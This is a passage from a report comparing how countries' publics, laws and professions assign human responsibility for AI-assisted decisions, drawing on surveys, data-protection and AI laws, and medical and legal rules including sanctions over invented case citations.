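In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) measured behaviour with small sums of money at stake. In one game, the first player could trust the second, who then chose either to give both players 70 points or to keep 100 and leave the first with nothing. When the first player was an AI, 56% of Japanese participants chose the equal split, compared with 34% of Americans. When the first player was a human, 66% of Japanese participants and 75% of Americans chose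 it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across this game and a second one, Japanese participants who took advantage of a cooperative AI also reported more guilt than Americans who did (2.5 compared with 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6).

Karpus and colleagues mention a common explanation, that Buddhist and animist traditions make Japanese people more willing to see objects as having souls, but they also cite a review in which people in Japan and Korea viewed robots less positively than Westerners did. Whatever the cause, the results of the games are consistent with the mine experiment, in which fewer Japanese participants rejected the idea of blaming the robot. Some Japanese people may be readier to treat a machine as something that people can wrong or blame. This is separate from the hypothesis about individuals and groups, and it has no clear implication for who should answer,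 because a person can feel guilty about cheating an AI and still expect the director of a benefits agency to apologise for what an AI does.

The hypothesis therefore has reasonable support for human errors in Japan and the United States, but very little so far for errors that involve AI.

### Democracy, distrust, knowledge and age

Countries also differ in their politics, public services and populations. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, combined surveys of 48,340 people in 47 countries with an index that rates how democratic countries are from 0 to 10. People in more democratic countries accepted and trusted AI less. Acceptance was 0.133 points lower on a seven-point scale for each extra point on the index. This difference fell to 0.046 points after they adjusted for national differences in age, education, income, knowledge of AI and other factors. At that rate,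 a country five points more democratic than another would score only about a quarter of a point lower on acceptance.

The link between democracy and acceptance held after controlling for individualism, which suggests that this part of culture does not fully explain it. The link also held with democracy scores from 2017, before the recent AI boom. One of the study's suggested reasons is that people used to opaque decisions come to demand fewer explanations. For example, a claimant who has never received an explanation from an official might not expect one from an AI system.

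But 47 countries are too few to separate causes that tend to occur together, and people can accept AI while still expecting someone to answer for it. People in authoritarian states may also be wary of criticising a technology their government promotes.

Greater trust in institutions could make people either more or less willing to accept AI. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) distinguishes people who welcome AI because they trust institutions to manage it from people who welcome it as a substitute for humans they distrust. A claimant who has had to bribe officials might prefer software for the second reason. Neither reason depends on how people view groups or individuals.

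Comparing groups within a country is useful because it holds the national setting roughly constant. *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?* (Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues, 2024) describes an American experiment on automated cameras that catch drivers at red lights. Black participants supported the cameras more than white participants did when researchers had drawn their attention to the racial make-up of the local police. People who expect unfair treatment from an officer have a reason to prefer a machine. But distrust of human officials does not produce a general preference for software. The same review cites a poll in which 61% of black Americans and 49% of white Americans thought it unfair to score people's criminal risk by algorithm.

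In the seven-country experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, trust in government did not predict whether people supported regulating AI. People who considered AI risky, or who knew more about it, were more supportive of regulation. But *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a study in which knowing how AI works increased support for the technology. Knowing more about AI can apparently increase support for both the technology and its regulation, so a country's enthusiasm for AI is a poor guide to whether its people still want someone to answer for decisions made with it.

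The best case that individual characteristics explain the differences between countries comes from Sidhu and colleagues, who surveyed about 17,000 people in 16 OECD countries. They told respondents that an algorithm would replace a human decision maker, for instance in choosing whose taxes to audit, and listed eight reasons for a government to do this, such as reducing fraud or avoiding officials' biases. The share who accepted at least five of the reasons ranged from 44.3% in France to 67.2% in Italy. The researchers attribute most of this variation to individual characteristics, including age, education, gender and income.

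This is hard to take literally because the reported effects are small. The oldest and youngest participants differed by 0.15 on a scale from 0 (no reasons accepted) to 1 (all eight). If their ages ran from 18 to 90, two countries whose average ages were ten years apart would differ by only about 0.02. Women scored 0.04 lower than men, but every country has roughly as many women as men. Such differences are unlikely to account for a 23-point gap between France and Italy. A safer conclusion is that views vary much more within each country than between countries.

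Even the direction of the age effect is uncertain. Older people were more accepting in this survey, but *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites studies in Britain, Australia and Serbia in which younger people were more accepting. The OECD fieldwork covered only Canada and Europe, so it can't show how much culture contributes to differences between, say, Europe and East Asia. It also took place in 2019 and 2020, before most people had used a chatbot.

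Flanders and Nungsari covered a wider range of countries, using World Values Survey data from 24 countries on whether people thought AI was good or bad for humanity. They sorted 40,960 people into eleven groups by their values and social position, from secular liberals to religious traditionalists, without using their opinions of AI. Among people who expressed a view, the share who thought AI was good ranged from 49% to 62% across the groups. Group membership accounted for less than 1% of the variation in individual answers. People's views on whether science and technology make the world better were a better predictor.

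That is evidence against treating a religious or traditional outlook as a general explanation for attitudes to AI. It is weaker evidence about blame, because someone who thinks AI is good for humanity may still want a hospital director to resign over the AI's mistakes.

### When the same number means different things

Some apparent differences between countries may come from the way people fill in questionnaires. Suppose Kowal rates Dunn's responsibility for her underpayment as 7 out of 7, the agency's as 6 and the software's as 5, while a claimant in another country gives 5, 4 and 3. The second claimant may hold everybody less responsible, or she may avoid the top of the scale. Researchers can correct for such habits by subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings, which gives both claimants scores of +1, 0 and −1. But if the second claimant did blame everyone less,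 the adjustment has removed a real difference.

Zemba and colleagues adjusted the school-lunch ratings in this way. The Japanese students still blamed the new principal more than the Americans did, so a habit of giving high ratings probably doesn't explain that result. After the adjustment, the Americans blamed the cook more than the Japanese students did, as the cultural hypothesis predicts. This difference probably didn't show in the original ratings because both groups were near the top of the scale.

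The Indian results need the same check. A habit of choosing high numbers could have raised the ratings for the AI, its programmer and its producer. It would show less in people's ratings of themselves, which were high in both samples. In the mine experiment, the lower overall blame in Japan could likewise reflect caution about choosing high numbers. The difference between blame for the robot and blame for the human is more reliable. The experiment randomly assigned participants in each country to read about one or the other, so such habits should have affected both sets of ratings about equally.

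Some differences between countries may come from the samples rather than from culture. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) compared preferences for ethical principles in four countries, and its Chinese participants were 32.5 years old on average, while its Americans were 42. In the mine experiment, the Japanese students were 21 on average and the American online workers nearly 37. Statistical adjustment can correct for age, but not for the absence of people whom online surveys never reach, such as farmers with no internet connection or pensioners who avoid computers, and these people may be the ones who most need a human official.

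Survey results also depend on how researchers treat people who answer "don't know". When Flanders and Nungsari estimated the share of people in each country who could give an opinion of AI, this choice changed the estimate by as much as 32.4 percentage points. The data for Morocco and Singapore include nobody who had not heard of AI, which may reflect the questionnaire or its translation rather than universal awareness.

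The word "responsible" is harder to deal with than either of these. People in Kashiwa who held the new manager responsible also tended to want him to apologise and lose money. An American might think a new principal should apologise on the school's behalf but still not call her responsible, if he takes the English word to imply that she caused the harm. He and a respondent in Kashiwa would then give different ratings even though they wanted the same thing.

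Researchers often check a translation by having someone translate it back into the original language, as Komatsu and colleagues did. This catches mistakes, but two words can be standard translations of each other and still have different associations. It helps to ask about concrete consequences, as Zemba and colleagues did when they asked whether the new principal should take a pay cut. The Japanese average was 1.84 and the American average 1.03, so the difference in how the two groups judged leaders does not depend entirely on one word. Mehra's cartoons avoided the problem in the stories, but participants still needed instructions.

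### Regions with too little evidence

Most of the experiments on culture and blame compare the United States with Japan or, less often, China. Zemba and colleagues limited their claims to East Asia because they knew of no evidence from elsewhere that people credit groups with as much agency as individuals. They also distinguished this view of groups from collectivism, which covers many other social values. A high national score for collectivism therefore does not by itself predict that people will want a leader to answer.

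None of the cross-cultural experiments on AI reports separate results for a country in Africa, the Arab world or Latin America. The World Values Survey data include Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Morocco, Bolivia, Colombia, Guatemala and Peru, but the survey's only question about AI was whether it is good or bad for humanity. The study of democracy includes Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, but it measured acceptance and trust. Neither source shows whether people in these regions would hold an official, a minister, an agency or a software company responsible for a wrong decision.

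Filling the gap with results from other places would be risky. Flanders and Nungsari trained a statistical model on 23 of their 24 countries and used it to predict opinions of AI in the one left out, repeating this for each country. For Egypt, Morocco, Bangladesh and Indonesia, the predictions were little or no better than chance. If findings from elsewhere cannot predict whether Egyptians think AI is good or bad, a ministry in Cairo should not rely on Japanese or American experiments to learn whom Egyptians would want to answer for its mistakes.

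## How law in different regions makes someone answerable

A ministry that knows little about what its own public expects can at least look at other countries' laws. Laws on automated decisions are easier to compare by what they guarantee than by region. Some give the person affected a right to have a human review their case. Others require the agency to put a capable person in charge of the software, or forbid the software from making the decision. A few place duties on an individual listed on a register, and some place them all on the organisation.

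These laws add to older rights. In Great Britain, for example, Kowal could ask the agency to reconsider most benefit decisions, whether made by an officer or a computer, and then appeal to an independent tribunal. The newer laws matter more when a bank or an employer turns somebody down, because people usually have no right to appeal an ordinary refusal.

### A right to human review

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, contains the best-known right of this kind. Article 22 bars organisations from making decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people solely by automated processing, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side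 and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

The word "solely" leaves a loophole. Because Peter Dunn confirmed Kowal's payment, her agency could claim that a human had made the decision. European data-protection authorities do not accept token review, and their guidance calls for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

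Britain has since loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on this took effect in February 2026, generally permits solely automated decisions, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and Dunn's click probably wasn't meaningful involvement.

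Under this test, Kowal can demand that another human intervene only if Dunn's click counts as meaningless. That is fair if he really considered her file, but it gives an agency that wants fewer requests for review a reason to overstate what its officers do.

The European Commission proposed its own changes to Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, described them as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, seemed to have dropped the changes from an early draft. The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next step was three-way negotiations over the final text, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The original Article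 22 remains in force until those negotiations produce a law.

Brazilians can demand a review of a solely automated decision, such as a loan refusal, but another program may carry out the review. The country's 2018 data-protection law originally let people ask for a review by a natural person. An emergency measure removed the reference to a natural person that December, before the law took effect. Congress voted to restore it, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the clause in 2019, arguing that it would make many companies' business models unworkable and reduce the supply of credit. In December 2024 the Senate passed an AI bill that included a right to human review.

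### A duty to appoint a capable overseer

A right to review helps only people who ask for it, and only after a mistake. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires people to supervise high-risk AI systems while they are in use. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk uses include hiring, education, policing, the courts and access to essential services.

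*Article 14* of the EU AI Act also requires suppliers to build high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), interpret the output, override it and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second check for police and border control if it would be disproportionate.

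The arrangement at Dunn's desk would not meet these standards, because he had no way to interpret the total on his screen. An organisation can also comply formally without changing much. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisation chart and assume this is enough.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If Kowal lived in the EU, she might have to wait even longer, because public authorities have until August 2030 to make the systems they already use comply, unless the design changes significantly before then.

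The Act may never cover some harmful software, because its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The arithmetic behind Australia's Robodebt scheme would probably fall outside that definition.

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out the Act's right to an explanation for people who believe that a decision based on a high-risk system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The organisation must answer, but it can choose who writes the explanation.

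It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 today. Austria's social-affairs ministry told consumers that it would apply from 2 August 2026 (Sozialministerium, 2025). The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the delay is limited to Chapter III. Article 86 is in another chapter, so the delay should not affect it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in Chapter III. Even when the right applies, it may add little to the similar right in the GDPR, according to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society.

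South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, likewise requires human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, a category that includes hiring, lending and decisions about public services. A simpler British rule has since 1998 allowed a computer to make social security decisions on the minister's behalf, provided that an officer is responsible for operating it.

### Decisions that only a human may make

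California goes further with health insurers, which may refuse to pay for treatment that is not medically necessary. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide what is necessary, after considering the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

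China's Supreme People's Court set a similar limit for judges in an opinion of December 2022. Under the opinion, AI may not replace a judge in deciding a case, however advanced the technology becomes. Its output is only for reference, and judges can stop using AI at any time. Whoever gives a judgment remains responsible for it, even if AI suggested it.

Canada's federal government reserves only the more serious decisions for humans. Its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact. At the top two levels, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse, a human must make the final decision. At the lower two, the system can decide alone, but people are still entitled to an explanation and to information about how to challenge the result.

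Under Canada's rules, Kowal's £180 a month might well belong at a lower level, since the agency can repay it. Her rent arrears are harder to undo, and an eviction would be harder still. The level depends on whether whoever assesses the system foresees such effects, long before Kowal makes her claim.

A rule that reserves a decision for a human also doesn't guarantee that the human spends much time on it. California's rule at least specifies what the professional has to consider, which gives a regulator or court something to check.

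### An individual on a register

British banking rules come closest to a legal demand for a named human. After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament decided that individual bankers were too hard to hold to account, and the Senior Managers Regime began in 2016. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval, and a written statement sets out what he or she is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can act against the manager personally, but it has to show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

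Regulators have already applied the regime to a software failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that the bank supervised its main supplier properly. He was responsible for checking that the supplier was ready, even though he had not written the software.

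The reasonable-steps test addresses the objection that named people make convenient scapegoats. Under it, Abarca has a defence if he did what he reasonably could in his position. The people named under the regime are also senior enough to delay a launch or replace a supplier. If the regime covered benefits agencies, the person on the register would probably be the director who bought the software, not Dunn.

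But the manager answers to the regulator, not to customers. A TSB customer could look up Abarca's role but had no right to question him, and any compensation came from the bank.

### Leaving it to the organisation

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, creates no right to human review and no duty to appoint an overseer. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful uses and issue guidance, but the Act sets no fines. Someone harmed by an AI-assisted decision has to rely on ordinary law, mostly by suing the organisation.

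This approach can still be demanding if the liability is strict. New EU rules on product liability, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make its manufacturer pay for injury, damaged property and lost data without proof of fault. They do not cover purely financial losses, so they would not help Kowal recover her £180 a month.

### Who learns the name

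Most of these laws give some human a task. Far fewer entitle anyone to know who that human is.

| Law | Individual with a duty | Who must be able to learn the name |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human reviewer | Nobody, as a rule |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Human reviewer | Nobody, as a rule |
| Brazil's data-protection law | None | – |
| EU AI Act | Overseer | Nobody outside the organisation |
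| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Supervisor | Not set by the Act itself, which leaves details to a decree |
| Canada's directive | Human decision-maker for high-impact cases; assistant deputy minister for the system | Nobody; the duties belong to posts |
| California's SB 1120 | Physician or other professional | The doctor who requested the treatment |
| China's court opinion | Judge | The parties, because judges sign their judgments |
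| UK Senior Managers Regime | Senior manager | The regulator and the public |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | None | – |

South Korea's law may be an exception among general AI laws. A draft of its decree reportedly required companies to publish the name and contact details of the person supervising a high-impact system.

European law tends to protect the employee's identity. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in the case of a Finnish bank customer who wanted to know which employees had looked at his data. It held that people have a right to such names only if they need them to exercise their rights and the employees' own rights do not outweigh that need. Kowal might argue that she cannot contest her payment without knowing who approved it, but the agency could reply that she can do so by writing to it.

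California's arrangement is the most practical. An older part of the same statute requires the insurer to give the requesting doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a refusal. The doctor can then call that person to contest the decision on roughly equal terms. The patient is entitled to written reasons but not to the name.

Doctors in California, judges in China and bankers in Britain are individually answerable under duties that were not written for AI. Lawmakers either kept AI from weakening these existing duties or applied them to a new kind of software. General AI laws, which have to cover uses as different as recruitment and border control, mostly impose duties on organisations.

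### Whether laws follow public opinion

Regional differences in what people expect may be linked to these laws in three main ways. Governments may legislate because voters want a human to be responsible. People may come to expect what the law already gives them, so that someone who once had a human review a refused loan asks for the same next time. Or trust in institutions may influence both, for instance if people who trust their officials are happy for them to regulate AI and also expect them to listen to complaints.

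Countries where people want similar things do not always have similar laws. In the hospital survey, a large majority on every continent covered wanted a doctor to have the final say, yet the laws range from California's ban on automated refusals to Japan's reliance on guidance. Japan's approach is also puzzling because Japanese students were readier than American ones to hold a new school principal responsible for a predecessor's accident, but the country's AI law does not make any leader answerable. Perhaps people there rely on custom to make leaders apologize.

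The seven-country experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* compares countries more directly. In December 2025, 14,239 people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. They then chose between pairs of proposed rules, which varied in their aim (safety or innovation) and in who would write them (governments or technology firms).

| Country | Average agreement that AI requires regulation | Preferred aim | Preferred rule-maker |
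|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | No clear preference | Government |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Government |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Technology firms, slightly |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, modestly | No clear preference |

Across all seven countries, people were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. The researchers compared these preferences with each major power's policy. The EU's approach was the most consistent with them. The American approach, which emphasises innovation and leaves much to the market, was the least consistent with people's preferences, even with those of Americans. So American federal policy has not followed public opinion, although some states have been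 stricter.

AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports a similar mismatch. It surveyed 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States in April 2025. People in all six countries wanted the government to decide whether AI is safe and did not want companies free to develop it without restrictions. But governments were moving to ease regulation. The European Commission, for example, had announced that it would withdraw a proposed AI liability directive.

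But these publics also thought that rules should cover only high-risk systems, which is roughly the AI Act's approach, and many people gave ambivalent answers.

Organised groups may influence these laws more than general opinion does. BEUC (2026), a European federation of consumer organisations, reports that it successfully called for the right to explanation in Article 86. Lobbyists have an interest in claiming such successes, and BEUC may have wanted the right more than most consumers did. In Brazil the pressure was to weaken such rights, since Bolsonaro's reasons for removing the human reviewer were mainly about companies and credit.

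Neither survey included a question about who should answer for an individual decision. A person may want the government to write safety rules but have no view on whether an official, a manager or an agency should explain a refused benefit. The evidence against the first account is therefore about AI policy in general, and laws on human review could still have followed public opinion more closely.

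### Whether laws teach people what to expect

The best hint that laws shape demand comes from Ehret (2022), *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, though the experiment was not designed to test this. Ehret showed 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, Chile, China and India five pairs of algorithms and asked which one in each pair the government should prohibit. The algorithms varied in seven features, including how they handled personal data, whether they discriminated and whether they threatened the participant's job. The table shows how many percentage points each of three faults added to the probability that a participant chose to prohibit an algorithm. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant by the usual standard.

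| Fault | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collects data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3* | +9* | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4* | +2* |
| Creates a risk of unemployment | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |

When the experiment took place in 2019, the GDPR had applied in Germany and the United Kingdom for about a year, and people had received many emails asking for consent. Collecting data without consent counted most heavily against an algorithm in those two countries. Attitudes to unemployment, which the GDPR does not cover, varied less between countries.

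The law may have produced that pattern by teaching people to care about consent, but there are other possible explanations. Germans may have had strict privacy laws for decades because they already cared about privacy. Ehret favours a theory that people in richer countries are freer to worry about values as well as jobs. This would also explain why discrimination mattered more in Germany and Britain than in China and India. It doesn't explain Chile, where people objected to discrimination but apparently not to the loss of privacy.

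The samples are also too small and unrepresentative to support more than tentative conclusions. They averaged under 190 people per country, all volunteers from online panels, and the Indian sample was 70% male and mostly urban and educated.

Other results count against a strong version of the theory. AlgoSoc found no notable differences between the six countries it surveyed in the wish for a right to complain when AI systems do not respect people's rights and interests. By then, Denmark and the Netherlands had been under the GDPR for seven years, while the United States still had no general federal privacy law. If law had created this wish, it should be stronger in those two countries than in the United States. However, almost everyone would agree that people should be able to complain when their rights are violated, so the survey statement may have been too easy to agree with for any difference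 to show.

In 2023 Australia had no general right to human review like the GDPR's, but the Australians in the hospital survey were about as likely as the Europeans to want a doctor to have the final say. Although the Australian sample was small, there is no sign that the legal right made Europeans more likely to want this.

Germany's middling score for regulation is harder to interpret. Germans live under the most extensive AI law of the seven countries, but they were slightly less likely than the British or Americans to agree strongly that AI requires regulation. The law may not have shaped their expectations, or they may want less regulation because they feel the law already deals with the problem. The ratings are also imprecise measures of national opinion. Chinese participants rated every proposal highly, and the British average relies on a small number of people with little education,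 whose answers the researchers counted up to 16 times each to make the sample representative.

People can only learn from a law they know about. Austria's consumer guide is one way they might find out. It told the public about the right to an explanation before that right took effect, so it may also have taught readers to expect something they cannot yet use. Someone who asks for an explanation and receives a letter about Chapter III may end up expecting less of the law than someone who had never heard of it.

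### Whether trust explains both

In the seven-country experiment, neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms predicted support for regulating AI. This counts against the third account, although that account would explain why laws and expectations sometimes match without either causing the other.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because the analysis compared people only with others in the same country, so trust could still explain differences between countries. For example, Germans might trust their institutions more than Brazilians do, which could make both German voters and German lawmakers more willing to rely on public officials. Two Germans with different levels of trust might still give similar answers because they grew up with the same expectations.

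The answers about who should write the rules offer some support for this kind of difference, since people in Brazil, India and South Africa did not share the other countries' preference for government. The researchers suggest that people turn to private alternatives when the state is poorly equipped to govern a complex technology. This explanation concerns the state's competence as much as trust in it, and the researchers proposed it after seeing the results from seven countries.

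Trust could also make people more likely to expect a human to help them but less likely to demand a legal right to that help. A claimant who trusts the benefits agency may see no need for a legal right to a human reviewer because she assumes that someone would help if she rang, while one who distrusts it may strongly want that right. If an account allows trust to move expectation and demand either together or in opposite directions, it needs more precise predictions before anyone can test it.

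### How researchers could tell the accounts apart

Repeating surveys over time would help most. All the surveys described here recorded opinion once, so none can show whether the law changed before or after what people wanted changed. Because the EU's duties have been postponed, researchers could ask people in several member states and in nearby countries outside the EU what they would want after an AI-assisted refusal, once before December 2027 and again a few years later.

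The accounts predict different results:

- If the law followed opinion, demand for a human should already be higher in the EU before the duties begin, with no particular rise afterwards.
- If the law teaches people, demand should rise more in the EU than outside it, especially among those who have heard of their rights or used them.
- If trust drives both, demand should rise or fall with trust in institutions, whether or not the law has changed.

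Repeating Ehret's experiment would be another way to use the timing of laws as evidence. China adopted a comprehensive data-protection law in 2021, India adopted one in 2023, and Chile replaced its old one in 2024. If people learn from such laws to object to data collection without consent, the gap between those countries and Germany should have narrowed, although seven years of news about AI would have affected opinion too.

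An experiment within one country could isolate the effect of the law more cleanly. Researchers could tell a random half of the participants that they have a legal right to human intervention, then ask everyone what they would want and what they would expect after being refused a loan. Both questions matter because a law might raise people's expectations without changing what they want. A Brazilian, for example, may want a human to look at the refusal but not expect anyone to do so.

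No known study has done any of this for the question of who should answer for an AI-assisted decision. If laws do shape what people expect, Europeans would probably come to expect a trained but anonymous reviewer inside an organisation, while Californian doctors would expect a name and a telephone number.

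## How professions make their members answer for AI-assisted work

Medicine, law, engineering and auditing made their members personally answerable long before anyone used AI, and they mostly apply the same rules to AI-assisted work. In California, having a name and telephone number is useful partly because the person who answers is also licensed and could lose that licence.

Suppose Anna Kowal hires a solicitor to sue the benefits agency, and the solicitor has an AI system draft the claim. Five things make the solicitor answer for it:

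- Her licence. She can conduct the case only while she is authorised to practise, so a regulator can end her career.
- Her signature, which tells the court who vouched for the document.
- A duty of care, under which Kowal can sue her if the work falls below the standard of a reasonably competent solicitor.
- Discipline by people who know the job and can tell a forgivable slip from carelessness.
- Compulsory insurance, which pays Kowal if the solicitor can't.

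Peter Dunn has only the signature.

These arrangements apply regardless of who produced the first draft. A solicitor who signs a trainee's work is responsible for it, and regulators treat software's work in much the same way. Clients have good reason to expect this, because they hired the solicitor and usually have no contract with the software company. A similar expectation may explain why most patients in the mental health and dentistry surveys held the clinician responsible for an AI-assisted error, although the surveys did not ask for reasons.

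Insurance may be the weak point in making professionals answer for AI-assisted work. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion, for use in several kinds of liability policy, that covers claims involving AI. If such exclusions became common, a client could win her case against a professional who had relied on AI and find that nobody could pay her.

### Doctors

The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) is the closest thing doctors have to a global rule. The association, a federation of national medical associations, wants a "physician in the loop", meaning that a licensed physician reviews AI outputs and keeps final authority over them before they affect a patient's care. It holds that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment must always lie with the physician.

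A later paragraph on liability, however, calls for accountability to be shared among developers, doctors and health-care organisations "rather than defaulting to a single actor alone". The two demands are compatible if the doctor has to explain the decision to the patient while several parties pay for any harm. But the statement uses "accountability" for both and gives no rule for dividing the payment. Webinar notes published by the World Medical Association (2025) leave the same gap, since they state that physicians remain ultimately responsible but that liability still needs to be clarified.

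The statement also says hospitals should track AI recommendations and how they relate to doctors' final decisions. Such a log could help show whether a doctor had really reviewed the recommendations, for example by revealing that a radiologist had accepted 400 in a row at four seconds each. But the statement says that data about clinicians must not be repurposed to penalise them, and that using it for administrative oversight requires separate ethical review and consent. Doctors have a legitimate fear of constant surveillance, but a disciplinary panel might need the log as evidence.

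National authorities in several regions take a similar line on who is responsible:

| Country | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Health ministry notice, 2018 | The doctor, not the program, makes the diagnosis and is responsible for the final judgement. |
| United States | Federation of State Medical Boards, 2024 | A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to give reasons for it, and one who departs from it should record why. |
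| Australia | Ahpra, the national regulator of health practitioners, 2024 | Practitioners remain responsible for safe care whatever technology they use, and must apply their own judgement to its output. |
| China | Rules on online medical care, 2022 | AI may not stand in for the doctor in a consultation or generate prescriptions automatically. |

The American guidance is the most useful for making professionals answer for their decisions because it calls for reasons when they agree with the machine as well as when they disagree. Under Nevada's plan for unemployment benefits, only disagreement would have drawn scrutiny.

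These countries have very different laws on automated decisions, yet their medical authorities all leave the decision with the doctor. Doctors' organisations continue to press for this. Physicians Practice (2026) reported that the American Medical Association adopted new policies in June to keep AI under physician oversight. The guidance does not show how often regulators discipline doctors for trusting AI too much.

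### Lawyers and invented citations

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties of competence, confidentiality, supervision and honesty to generative AI. How much lawyers must check AI output depends on the tool and the task. For example, they may use AI to suggest ideas with little checking, but they must verify any authorities they cite to a court. Courts have publicly punished lawyers many times for failing to do so. The opinion is advisory, and state courts and bars enforce their own rules.

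The best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, came a year earlier, in 2023. A New York lawyer suing an airline for an injured passenger used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. He was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague signed the filing that cited them, and did so without reading any of the cases. When the airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, the two men stood by them. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge falsely named as having written one of the decisions. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but the rules make the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for its accuracy.

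The colleague's position resembles Dunn's, but the court could fairly blame him because he could have looked up the cases in a few minutes and had the training and authority to refuse to sign.

In June 2025 the High Court in London considered two cases in which lawyers had cited authorities that did not exist. In one, a barrister had cited five fictitious cases. In the other, a claim for about £89 million against a bank, 18 of the 45 cited cases were fictitious. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it. The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer had depended on his client for the accuracy of legal research. It referred both lawyers to their regulators and warned that future offenders could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a criminal charge. It also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to prevent this,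 and said that courts would ask in future cases whether they had done so.

An American judge took a different approach a month later in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a case against a former head of Alabama's prisons. One lawyer had added invented citations from ChatGPT to two filings, and two colleagues had let the filings go out under their names without checking them. The judge publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and ordered them to show her decision to their clients, opponents and judges in other cases. She reasoned that fines were not deterring lawyers. She did not punish their firm, because it had warned its staff about AI and acted responsibly once it learned of the problem.

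In 2025, the regulator in Victoria, Australia, took away a solicitor's right to run his own practice and required him to work under supervision for two years after he gave a family court a list of cases that did not exist. In 2024, a court in British Columbia, Canada, ordered a lawyer to pay personally for the time her opponents had spent on two invented cases.

By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 decisions about invented material in a public database, many of them involving people who represented themselves. Sanctions may still deter some misuse, since far more people were using AI by then, but signatures clearly did not stop careless filing. Opponents do not reliably catch fabrications either. In September 2025, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated, but refused to award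 costs to the other side, partly because it had not noticed the fabrications.

Invented cases are the easiest kind of AI error to punish, because a disciplinary panel can check whether a case exists. An AI system that misreads a real judgment can do a client just as much harm, but the panel would find it much harder to decide whether a competent lawyer should have caught the mistake.

### The engineer's seal

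In the United States and Canada, a licensed engineer puts a personal seal on plans for a building or bridge. The seal means the engineer prepared the plans or directed the work closely enough to take responsibility for it. American rules call this "responsible charge".

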